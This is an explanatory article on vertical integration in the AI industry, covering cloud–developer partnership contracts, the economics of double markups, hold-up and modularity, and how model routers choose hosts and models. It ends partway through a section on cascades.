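# Vertical integration and independent layers in the AI industry: how full-stack providers affect routers, model hosts and tool makers

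## The layers of the AI industry and the firms that span them

The AI industry has several layers. Some companies design chips, some run data centres, some train models, some sell software developers access to models, and some make the applications people use. A company that owns several adjacent layers is vertically integrated, and the industry often calls it a full-stack provider. An independent firm sells one layer and depends on other companies for the rest. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine, while OpenRouter sells developers a single connection to several hundred models that other companies make. The two kinds of firm trade with each other constantly, and one company is often another's supplier, customer, shareholder and competitor at the same time. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain,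 France and the European Union have opened inquiries into such ties since 2023.

### One request, from the editor to the chip

A programmer asks a coding tool why a test fails. The tool is a harness, which is software around a model that gives the model abilities, such as reading files and running commands, and a loop in which to use them. The harness combines the question, the relevant files and a description of these abilities into one long text and sends it to the model. The programmer pays the tool maker, often through a monthly subscription, and the tool maker pays for all the layers below.

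The text travels through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request output from another. Model companies normally charge for API use by the token, a fragment of text that is about three quarters of an English word by OpenAI's rule of thumb. If the harness sends 40,000 tokens and the model writes 2,000 back, at illustrative prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the exchange costs 15 cents, with 12 cents for reading and 3 cents for writing. The reply may be only a request to open another file. The harness then opens it and sends everything again. Thirty such rounds cost $4.50, and a tool maker that charges a flat subscription has to cover that cost itself.

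Many tool makers send their requests through a gateway, a single connection to many models with shared billing, logging and failover (switching to another supplier when one breaks down). The gateway company keeps a share of the money tool makers spend through it, called its take rate. If a tool maker spends $100 and the gateway pays $95 of it to model companies, the take rate is 5%. A gateway may also contain a router, which chooses the model, or the company running the model, for each request. Many firms sell both, so the two are easy to confuse. Frontier's *Rent the Models. Own the Rules* (2026), a market guide for corporate buyers, treats a marketplace of models, an intelligent selector and a gateway that enforces a company's policies as different products. It adds that a route can specify the hosting company, region, account, settings, permitted fallback and check on the result, as well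 as the model.

Who receives the next payment depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the parameters private, and the request goes either to the developer's own API or to a cloud company with a contract to sell the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model. A company that does this as a business is a model host, and it receives the payment for the tokens.

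Running a model requires data centres full of specialised chips, and much of the money goes there. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, according to share prospectus figures reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). A year earlier, those costs were about twice its revenue. These figures cover the whole company, so they do not show the cost of answering one request.

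The owner of the data centre in turn pays a chip designer such as Nvidia or AMD, which pays a manufacturer such as TSMC of Taiwan. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips. According to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), customers could not buy those chips, only rent time on them through the designer's cloud. This restriction has since loosened a little. Under an April 2026 agreement described by inter.capital, the chip company Broadcom will supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity on Google's chips from 2027 to 2031.

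### What counts as vertical integration

FTC staff divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. The coding request also passes through two more layers between the model and the application, developer access and routing, which independent firms sell separately.

Vertical integration means one company owns two successive layers and uses the output of the lower one as an input to the upper one. Ownership is essential to this definition. Google runs Gemini on its own chips, so its managers decide how much capacity Gemini gets. Anthropic runs Claude on Google's chips under a contract that sets the price, quantity and term, and Google keeps the chips when the contract ends. An integrated company can also sell to outsiders, as Google does here, and then it supplies a competitor of its own product.

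A firm can be large without spanning several layers. TSMC, which makes chips for both Nvidia and AMD, is very large within one layer. Its customers may worry about its prices, but they don't have to compete with a TSMC-designed AI chip.

Bundling means selling several products at one price, whether or not the same company made them. For example, a cloud company can bundle its own servers with a model that another firm trained. A company that owns two layers can also sell each one separately.

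Long supply contracts come closer to integration because they tie two companies together for years and involve sums too large for either to abandon easily. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts Anthropic's minimum commitments to three cloud companies at $276.2 billion. Anthropic must pay Google $121.3 billion of that, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. It has a right to capacity on agreed terms, but it does not own the data centres and has no say over what their owners build next or which other customers they serve.

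A minority stake gives an investor a share of the gains and sometimes a say in decisions, but not control of the company. Amazon has put $50 billion into OpenAI for roughly 5% of it, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which relies on the Financial Times. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12%, according to the prospectus exhibits cited in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Rijo also found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so even a minority investor can have considerable leverage.

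Two companies often have several of these ties at once. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, listing Google's shares in Anthropic and its cloud contract separately. Only four of the eighteen appear by name both in Anthropic's prospectus and in the other company's 2026 filings. Outsiders judging a firm's independence therefore often have only one side's account.

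### Who owns what in late 2026

The table shows the position of seven companies. Under chips, "owns" means the company designs AI chips, since manufacturing is a separate business. Several of the companies that design chips also buy them from Nvidia. "SpaceX" refers to SpaceXAI, the subsidiary that makes the Grok models.

| Company | AI chips | Data centres | Models | Own API | Marketplace for other firms' models | Applications |
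|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owns (TPU) | Owns | Owns (Gemini) | Owns | Owns | Owns (Search, Gemini app) |
| Microsoft | Owns (Maia) | Owns | Owns (MAI); also licenses OpenAI's | Owns | Owns | Owns (Copilot) |
| Amazon | Owns (Trainium) | Owns | Owns; also uses Anthropic's | Owns | Owns (Bedrock) | Owns (Alexa) |
| Meta | Owns some; buys many | Owns; also rents | Owns | Owns | Lacks | Owns (Facebook, Instagram) |
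| SpaceX | Buys (Nvidia) | Owns; rents capacity to Anthropic | Owns (Grok) | Owns | Lacks | Owns (Grok app, X) |
| OpenAI | Mostly rents; has a design project with Broadcom | Mostly rents | Owns | Owns | Lacks | Owns (ChatGPT) |
| Anthropic | Rents (Trainium, TPU, Nvidia, AMD) | Rents; has begun to lease dedicated sites | Owns (Claude) | Owns | Lacks | Owns (Claude app, Claude Code) |

A firm marked "owns" in the table can still depend heavily on another company. Microsoft has something in every column, yet most of its AI revenue comes from one outside developer, OpenAI. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. That is roughly 70% of Microsoft's estimated AI revenue of about $34 billion, and *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends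 ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) gives the same share. The figure is rough because the revenue estimate is extrapolated from a growth rate and the $24.1 billion includes a share of OpenAI's proceeds as well as payment for services. Microsoft has been trying to lower that percentage, and in June 2026 it released seven models of its own. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) links the release to new contract terms that leave Microsoft free to compete with OpenAI directly.

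Anthropic trains its own models, sells them through its own API and makes its own coding tool, so to an independent tool maker it is a full-stack competitor. But it buys its computing from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which have models that compete with Claude. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also Anthropic's shareholders and customers. Anthropic has warned investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn things from its usage that help them compete (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

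SpaceX became a supplier to Anthropic only in 2026. The contract it disclosed in May was for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital. By October, further deals had raised the potential total to $120.5 billion, Forlini reports. A contract with a 90-day exit protects Anthropic much less than ownership would, and less than its commitments to the three cloud companies do, but it leaves Anthropic freer to go elsewhere.

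To reduce this exposure, Anthropic built software that moves work between four families of chips, which makes any one supplier easier to replace. It also began a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and manage the buildings while Anthropic leases the computing for its own use. These leases cost $125.2 billion over five years. The programme brings Anthropic closer to owning the layer below it, though it still relies on contracts. Its total commitments keep growing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the purchase and lease obligations in the amended prospectus of 10 November, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion.

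### What the partnership contracts contain

Most contracts between cloud companies and model developers are secret. The best public source on their terms is the FTC staff report of January 2025, because the agency used its power to demand documents from five companies. The staff studied three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI ($13.75 billion invested, by public accounts), Amazon's with Anthropic ($8 billion) and Google's with Anthropic ($2.55 billion). The staff blacked out or merged many details to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which partnership a clause belongs to.

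In return for investing, the cloud companies received equity and some form of revenue share, including a share of revenue from the developer's own API. The developer also promised to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud, which the staff call circular spending. The documents show why this suited one cloud company, which reasoned that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally.

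Other clauses limited what the developer could do with its own product. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own API before offering it on its partner's cloud, or reserve a better version for direct customers. Such clauses also affect where independent firms can buy a model and how soon.

Information moved mainly towards the cloud companies. One cloud company could see its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends. At least one contract provided for engineers from one company to work inside the other, and one respondent described these engineers as the main way technical knowledge was passed on. The developers received technical support, a role in designing the next chips, and discounts on computing that were in some cases much larger than the advertised ones. Chip co-design has a drawback for the developer, because software written for one family of chips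 needs rewriting for another. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

The staff drew three concerns from this: that the partnerships could restrict other developers' access to computing and talent, that they could make it harder for a developer to leave, and that they gave cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor. The staff did not conclude that any of this had happened to an unlawful degree, and they said that a finding on competition would need evidence from firms outside the study. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chair a few days later, dissented from part of the report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the report's significance under the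 new administration as uncertain. The report is best read as evidence about contract terms up to late 2024.

Those terms have since changed considerably, especially between Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. A revision in October 2025 let OpenAI offer some products on other clouds but required API products developed with third parties to stay on Microsoft's Azure. In February 2026 OpenAI made Amazon the only outside cloud company to distribute its platform for teams of AI agents, and said it would use 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's chips (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). In April 2026 Microsoft gave up most of its remaining exclusivity. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs to 2032, is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a capped share of revenue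 until 2030, and its products will still be released first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.

Anthropic's ties to the cloud companies have grown since the FTC staff's study. The study recorded spending commitments of at least $4 billion to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google, and each now exceeds $100 billion. Microsoft, which had no stake in Anthropic at the time, has since become an investor and a supplier. The only exclusive cloud arrangement the FTC staff named, Microsoft's with OpenAI, has largely ended, and all three cloud companies now deal with both OpenAI and Anthropic. That probably eases the concern about exclusivity, but it does less to ease the concern about information, because more of a developer's competitors now see its orders.

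### The independent firms

Independent firms work at almost every point along the path of the coding request. Nscale rents out data-centre capacity to customers including Anthropic. Fireworks AI, a model host, runs open-weight models and sells the output. OpenRouter is a gateway that carries traffic to more than 400 models, according to *Stripe reportedly acquires OpenRouter, the AI model router, for over $7bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). That article and Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) both report that the payments company Stripe struck a deal in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter, so it is no longer independent in the same sense. Not Diamond sells routing, the choice of which model to use. Replit makes a coding tool that relies on other companies' models.

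Each of these independent routers, model hosts and tool makers has at least one full-stack company that is both a possible supplier and a possible rival. Anthropic sells model output to makers of coding tools and also has its own coding tool. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing and run marketplaces that do much of what a model host or a gateway does. The integrated company can therefore hurt the independent one by refusing to supply it, charging it more, or selling a competing product for less than the independent firm pays for its inputs.

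Young firms in a fast-moving industry often fail, and most of the causes have nothing to do with a supplier's conduct. A host may have paid too much for its chips, a router may save its customers less than it charges, or a tool may be worse than the one the model company makes. In each case, an integrated competitor may pick up the customers, and the founders may well blame it. To tell whether integration harmed a firm, one has to ask how the same firm, with the same costs and product, would have fared if its supplier had owned nothing in the firm's layer.

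## Why firms combine layers, and why they stay separate

The best-known economic reason for owning several layers is to avoid paying a supplier's markup. Companies also integrate to protect investments that depend on a single partner, to design products together and to collect data from users. Integration can also be a way to weaken rivals. Riordan (2005) describes how economists used game theory to identify when it does, and *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) presents a model of this kind for AI. But most of the reasons for integrating would apply even to a company with no rivals. Growing industries, however, often split into specialists.

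### Two markups instead of one

According to Gabrielsen, Johansen and Shaffer (2018), American courts in the mid-twentieth century were beginning to treat vertical integration as illegal in itself, much like a merger of competitors. Spengler (1950), in *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy*, objected that a merger of competitors often raises prices, while a merger of a supplier with its customer can lower them. It can do so by removing double marginalisation, in which two successive sellers each add a markup and the final price is higher than a single monopolist would choose.

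Suppose buyers buy Q units when the price is P = 100 − Q, each unit costs 20 to make, and selling it costs nothing extra. A company that both makes and sells the product earns a profit of (P − 20)(100 − P). This profit is zero at a price of 20, where there is no margin, and at 100, where there are no sales. It peaks halfway between, at 60. At that price, the company sells 40 units and earns 1,600.

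If the company is split in two, the upstream firm charges a wholesale price w and the retailer earns (P − w)(100 − P). The retailer earns most by setting P halfway between w and 100, so it sells (100 − w)/2 units. The upstream firm foresees this and maximises (w − 20)(100 − w)/2, which gives a wholesale price of 60. The retail price is then 80 and sales fall to 20 units. The upstream firm earns 800 and the retailer 400, or 1,200 together. Buyers also lose, as the total gap between what the product is worth to them and what they pay shrinks from 800 to 200.

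The retailer has no reason to fix this alone. If it cut its price to 79, it would sell 21 units and its profit would fall by 1 to 399, while the upstream firm's profit would rise by 40.

A contract can solve the problem without a merger. If the upstream firm charges 20 per unit plus a fixed fee, the retailer pays the true cost of each unit, so it sets a price of 60 and earns 1,600 before the fee. Any fee between 800 and 1,200 leaves both firms better off than with two markups. Large AI contracts work partly like this. When Anthropic has to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, an extra hour on those chips adds nothing to its bill until it has used up the commitment. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount. A small developer paying the list price per token has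 no such arrangement, and a large fixed fee could bankrupt it if its product failed.

The loss also depends on both firms having market power. If many identical retailers competed, they would sell at close to the wholesale price of 60, and the upstream firm would earn the whole 1,600. A supplier with a large margin therefore gains when the layers above it are cheap and competitive. Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish open-weight models, is consistent with this motive, but also with others. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists the agreement among Nvidia's November announcements.

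*Double Marginalization and Vertical Integration* (2021) examines how bargaining power affects double markups when a buyer does not know its suppliers' costs. The double markup is worst when the buyer has all the bargaining power over production, and it disappears when power is balanced. Integration removes it but also makes the buyer less likely to purchase from independent suppliers. The 2020 US merger guidelines were less cautious, stating that vertical mergers "often benefit consumers" by eliminating the double markup (quoted in Loertscher and Marx, *Double Markups, Information, and Vertical Mergers*, 2022). The FTC withdrew its support for the guidelines in 2021.

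### Where the margins are in AI

How much a company can save by integrating depends on the margin in the layer it takes over. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the product, is a rough guide. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026. It expects 71–72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion of its sales in the October quarter. If Nvidia earned its average margin on those sales, hyperscalers paid about $45 billion more than the products' direct cost. They could not save all of that by making their own chips, because they would have to pay for the design work and their own suppliers' margins.

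Cloud companies' figures are harder to compare. Microsoft reported a gross margin of 69% for its cloud business in the year to June 2025, but that business includes Office subscriptions. Renting out Nvidia chips can earn a far lower margin. The Information reported that Oracle kept about 14 cents of each dollar from such rentals in the three months to August 2025. A model company that built its own data centres and filled them with Nvidia chips would still pay Nvidia's markup, which is the largest.

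A model company can earn a high margin on each request while losing money overall. Anthropic's computing costs equaled 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, but in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reports an estimate that less than a third of that spending went on serving customers. By that estimate, computing for customers cost less than about 18% of revenue, leaving more than 80% before other direct costs such as support staff.

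Anthropic's total computing costs then rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter (Dina, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, 2026). Sacra notes that Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, and warns that the ratio is not a gross margin because it includes research. OpenAI's adjusted operating margin, which also counts research, was −109% in the same quarter (凤凰网, *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%*, 2026). The two companies' figures are hard to compare because Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels.

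These margins add up. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, about 81% of OpenAI's 2025 cost of revenue went to Microsoft. Microsoft in turn buys chips from Nvidia. A programmer using an independent coding tool may therefore pay four markups: the chip designer's, the cloud company's, the model company's and the tool maker's.

A supplier that invests in its retailer removes little of this double markup. In the numerical example, a supplier that owned 12% of the retailer (the cap on Amazon's stake in Anthropic) would lower its wholesale price only from 60 to about 57, and the retail price would fall from 80 to about 79. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that cloud companies gain twice when they fund model developers, because their stake rises in value and the developer spends the money on high-margin computing.

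The argument is weak for a router. In the example, the two firms' joint profit peaks at 1,600 when the retail price is 60, and it falls by the square of the difference between the retail price and 60. At a price of 80, the shortfall is 20 × 20 = 400. If the wholesale price is still 60, an intermediary that keeps 5% of spending raises the retail price to about 63.2, and the shortfall is about 10. Anyone who pays billions of dollars for a router must expect to gain something besides removing a 5% markup, perhaps its customers, its data or its future growth.

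### Contracts and the risk of hold-up

Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why companies exist if markets can coordinate production. He answered that using a market is costly, because someone has to find a supplier, negotiate, write a contract and enforce it. A company grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it. Oliver Williamson argued in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) that buying becomes expensive mainly when it involves an asset worth much more in one relationship than in any other.

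Suppose a supplier spends 100 on a data centre built to one customer's specification, and nobody else would pay more than 40 for it. Once the building is finished, the customer can threaten to leave and demand a price just above 40. Economists call this hold-up. A supplier that expects hold-up will not build unless the customer owns the site or signs a contract that is hard to escape.

Anthropic relies mostly on contracts for its infrastructure. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Some of its power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Williamson's theory predicts longer contracts for power, because a power connection cannot be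 moved to another site, whereas many customers can use the same chips. But power equipment also lasts longer than chips, which could explain the difference even if neither side feared hold-up. The 90-day exit in Anthropic's first SpaceX contract also fits the theory, because SpaceX supplies standard Nvidia chips that it could rent to someone else.

Long contracts leave Anthropic exposed to a fall in demand. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own obligations stay fixed. Owning data centres would not solve this, since an empty one also costs its owner money. Outside finance is expensive too. Rijo found that Broadcom's $42 billion of notes for Anthropic's chip rent carry 9% interest, which compounds instead of being paid in cash.

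Anthropic has also begun to buy chips and equip some sites that other companies operate, according to Tully, who puts chips and other equipment at about 80% of a data centre's cost. The risk of hold-up alone would not explain these purchases, because the building and its power supply are harder to move than the chips. According to Forlini, Anthropic says it expects "long-term economic advantages" from its direct programme, so avoiding its suppliers' margins is probably part of the reason.

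Economists still dispute the theory's most famous example. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that General Motors bought Fisher Body, which made its car bodies, because Fisher had exploited their contract. Coase re-examined the evidence in 2000 and concluded that no hold-up had occurred.

### Designing chips and models together

A company that makes both a chip and the models that run on it can fit each to the other. In 2013 Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need twice as much computing in its data centres, so they designed the first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Google's models could answer requests using imprecise arithmetic, which let the engineers give the chip 65,536 small multipliers and leave out features that a general-purpose processor needs. Norman Jouppi and colleagues reported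 in 2017 that the TPU ran Google's models 15 to 30 times faster than a contemporary processor or Nvidia chip, and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. Nvidia replied that its newer P40 chip was about twice as fast as the TPU. A specialist chipmaker that sells to everyone can also design for AI, so the lead from joint design may not last.

Later claims are more modest. In December 2024, Amazon said its Trainium2 chip gave 30–40% better performance for the price than the Nvidia-based servers it then rented out. In January 2026, Microsoft said its Maia 200 gave 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware in its data centres. Both figures come from the seller, and both combine the benefit of joint design with the saving on Nvidia's markup. If Nvidia charges $100 for a chip and a cloud company can get its own for $50, the cloud company gets more work per dollar even if its chip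 does only 60% as much. Comparing the chips' energy use or manufacturing cost would be a better test of the design itself.

Model companies have also started to design chips. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed chips by the end of 2029. But joint design does not require common ownership, since the partnerships the FTC staff studied already included it.

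### Learning from users

Data from applications give model companies a reason to offer their own applications. Gans, in *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, divides AI into linked markets for training data, the input data a model needs in use, and the predictions it produces. A coding tool connects all three. It sends the programmer's files to a model, shows the answer, and records whether the programmer accepts it. These records can be used to train the next model.

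In September 2025, the coding tool company Cursor reported that it had retrained the model behind its typing suggestions on users' reactions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. A model company without a coding tool would have to buy such data or persuade customers to share it. But the data also helped Cursor, then an independent firm, build a model of its own.

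In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) treat vertical integration and market tipping as the two main risks to competition in AI. A market tips when one company pulls so far ahead that rivals cannot catch up. Korinek and Vipra expect model companies to have growing incentives to combine both with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products, according to *AI monopolies* in Economic Policy. Usage data could link the two risks. If a better model attracts more users and their data improve it further, owning a popular application would help a leader stay ahead. Cursor's result shows that such data can improve a small, specialised model, but not how much they add to a large general one.

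### Specialists in a growing market

George Stigler, in *The Division of Labor Is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (1951), expected growth to break up integrated companies. Firms in a young industry have to do almost everything themselves, because nobody sells the parts and services they need. Some of these tasks would be cheaper at a larger scale than any one firm can reach. As the industry grows, demand becomes large enough for a specialist to do such a task for everyone. If the industry later shrinks, the specialist loses business and the remaining firms take the task back.

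Suppose that building and running a gateway costs $2 million a year in engineers' time, whatever the traffic. A tool maker that spends $5 million a year on models would pay only $250,000 to a gateway that charges 5% of that spending, so buying the service is cheaper. A tool maker that spends more than $40 million a year would save money by building its own. An independent gateway therefore needs many customers below that level, and its largest customers are the most likely to leave.

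Stigler also argued that the first specialist, even without competitors, could not charge more than the task would cost its customers to do themselves. This explains why a gateway's margin is thin and Nvidia's is large. A competent team can build a gateway in months, while a competitive AI chip takes years and a great deal of money to develop.

The theory is less clear about what happens when growth comes from a few enormous customers. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each buy enough computing to spread the cost of designing a chip over their own use, so growth has allowed them to integrate. Nvidia's sales provide some evidence on both sides. According to secwatch.observer, its data-centre revenue rose 110% in a year, while the portion from customers other than hyperscalers rose 195%, to $47.5 billion. This implies that sales to hyperscalers rose about 70%. Stigler would have expected demand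 to spread to many more buyers, but the slower growth in sales to hyperscalers may also mean that they are replacing some Nvidia chips with their own.

### Modules and the value of choice

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark explain specialisation through product design instead of market size. Their book *Design Rules* (2000) begins with IBM's System/360 computers of the 1960s. IBM made the design modular by fixing the rules for how processors, disk drives and other parts would connect, so each team could improve its part without consulting the others. Other companies soon learned the rules and sold disk drives that worked with IBM's machines.

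Modularity lets customers choose the best version of each layer. Suppose a product has six layers, two companies each attempt all six, and every attempt has a 50% chance of being good. If customers must buy the whole product from one company, the chance that at least one company gets all six layers right is about 3%. If they can combine layers from both companies, each layer has a 75% chance of at least one good version, and the chance of getting all six right rises to about 18%. The advantage grows with the number of companies trying and with the uncertainty of each attempt. Both are high in AI, where the best model for a task can change within months.

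The calculation assumes that any layer works equally well with any other. This is nearly true of tool makers and model hosts. Many hosts accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so a tool maker can often switch hosts by changing an address and a model name. The assumption holds less well for models and harnesses. In September 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, which it had trained specifically for its own coding tool, and such a model may perform worse in an independent harness. Chips are even harder to switch, because software has to be rewritten for them.

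*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) weighs this value of choice against the benefit of removing a markup. In its economic model, a developer licenses an AI model to a company that adapts it to a particular use. If the two merge, the licence fee disappears and adaptation becomes more profitable, so the merged company does more of it and starts the next period with more experience. But if the merged company must use its own AI model, it cannot switch to a newcomer's that might be cheaper to adapt. The main version of the economic model applies that restriction to all of the company's operations, and much of the harm from merging comes from this assumption. In practice, an integrated company can keep some choice. Microsoft, for example, owns AI models and still licenses OpenAI's.

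### When products become good enough

Clayton Christensen and Michael Raynor argue in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003) that the advantage moves from integrated companies to specialists as products improve. While a product falls short of what customers need, engineers often have to change several parts together to get the most performance. Standard interfaces limit these changes, so integrated companies do better. Once the product does more than most customers can use, they stop paying for further gains and care more about price, convenience and customisation. Companies that assemble standard modules compete better on these.

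The computer industry is their main example. IBM dominated mainframes with integrated designs, and later the makers of personal computers assembled machines from other companies' parts. These assemblers earned little, while Intel and Microsoft, which supplied the processor and operating system, earned a great deal. Christensen concluded that when one layer becomes interchangeable, profits tend to move to a neighbouring layer where performance still falls short.

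In AI, the argument applies task by task, because a model may be good enough to summarise a meeting years before it can be trusted with a month of engineering work. Integrated companies could therefore keep the hardest tasks while routers and open-weight models take the easier ones, some of which cheaper models can already handle. If models become interchangeable, profits might move down to chips or up to harnesses and applications. Under the theory, they would go to whichever layer still limits performance, which is hard to identify in advance.

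Apple is the best-known problem for this theory. Phones have been good enough for most people for years, yet Apple still makes its own processor, operating system and handset, and earns very high profits. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in 2013 that Christensen had relied too much on business customers, who buy on measurable features, whereas consumers keep paying for a better experience. If he is right, modular AI should win sooner among companies that compare the cost of each task than among people choosing an assistant for themselves. "Good enough" is also easy to define after the fact, so a test of the theory would have to set the threshold beforehand, for instance as the point at which customers stop paying extra for a better model.

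### Predictions that could fail

The explanations can all be partly true, since a company may make one input and buy another. They do predict different things, however.

| Explanation | Prediction for AI | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Double marginalisation | Companies enter layers with large margins, and their customers' prices then fall | Integration mostly into thin-margin layers, or no lower prices after a company replaces a costly supplier |
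| Hold-up | Long contracts or ownership for custom sites, shorter contracts for standard chips | Companies often build custom sites on short contracts, without ownership or guarantees |
| Joint design | In-house chips do more work per watt or per dollar of manufacturing cost | In-house chips win only because they avoid Nvidia's markup |
| Usage data | Model companies with popular applications improve faster at the tasks those applications cover | A model company without applications keeps pace on the same tasks |
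| Stigler's specialisation | Specialists take a growing share as more firms buy AI, and only the largest customers leave | Specialists lose share even among small and medium-sized customers |
| Baldwin and Clark's modularity | Independent firms do best where interfaces are standard | Integrated products improve faster even where customers can easily mix layers |
| Christensen's theory | Integrated companies lead on hard tasks and lose the tasks that cheaper models do well enough | Business customers keep paying more for integrated products on tasks where cheaper ones have long sufficed |

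A better test of the first prediction would compare the change in a company's prices after it integrates with the change over the same months for a similar product whose maker kept buying from outside suppliers. Looking only at the integrated company's prices is not enough, because the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly for integrated and independent companies alike, and a price cut after a merger may have nothing to do with the merger.

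## How model routers work and what they earn

A router needs little more than a price list and recent measurements to choose which company will run a given model. Choosing which model will answer is harder, because the router has to predict how good each model's answer will be, and routers are still not very good at that.

### Choosing a host

Several companies may run the same open-weight model at different prices and speeds. According to Sacra's *OpenRouter*, a company profile, OpenRouter picks among them by price, latency (the delay before an answer), throughput (how fast the tokens arrive) and uptime. If the first host is down or has reached its request limit, OpenRouter moves to another. Customers can add ":floor" to a model's name to get the cheapest host or ":nitro" to get the fastest. Sacra puts the delay OpenRouter adds at 25 milliseconds.

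If each of two hosts is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year, compared with about 88 hours for a single host. The real gain is smaller, because hosts may rent servers in the same data centre or face the same surge in demand.

None of this requires the router to understand the request. A competitor can read the same prices and take the same measurements.

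### Choosing a model

For a request x, a router that chooses among models picks the model m with the highest value of

q(m, x) − λc(m)

Here q is the predicted quality of the answer, such as the chance that it is correct, c is the model's cost, and λ (lambda) is how much quality the customer will give up to save a unit of cost. Suppose a cheap model has an 80% chance of answering correctly for 1 cent, and a strong model has a 95% chance for 10 cents. The strong model costs 9 cents more and raises the chance by 15 points, so each extra correct answer costs 60 cents. A customer who values a correct answer at more than that should set λ low enough to get the strong model. On an easier request, with chances of 97% and 98%, each extra correct answer would cost $9, and the same customer would probably want the cheap model.

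The router has to estimate q before any model has seen the request. Developers usually start by sending thousands of questions with known answers to every model and recording which models get each one right. One simple method, k-nearest neighbours, turns a new request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the most similar past questions. It then assumes that models that did well on those questions will do well on the new request. Other methods train a neural network to predict each model's success, or learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Isaac Ong and colleagues used such choices in 2024 to train RouteLLM, an early open-source router that picks between a strong model and a weak one.

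The choice of routing method seems to matter little. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five sets of questions. The best five, which included k-nearest neighbours, were within 0.22 percentage points of each other on average. On every set, even the best router fell 10 to 30 points short of an oracle, a hypothetical router that always picks a model that will be right, if there is one.

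The routers had mostly learned which models are good in general. More than half of the shortfall came from questions that only a few models could answer, where a model's overall quality is a poor guide. When Lu and Zhang's group retrained eight of the routers on 302,000 questions instead of 23,000 and used a larger network to read the requests, accuracy rose by only 1.24 points on average. They suggest that a router may need to see part of a model's attempt before choosing one.

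### Trying the cheap model first

A cascade sends the request to a cheap model, checks the answer, and calls a stronger model only if the check fails. FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published in 2023, introduced cascades of language models, according to the brief history in *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression* (2026).

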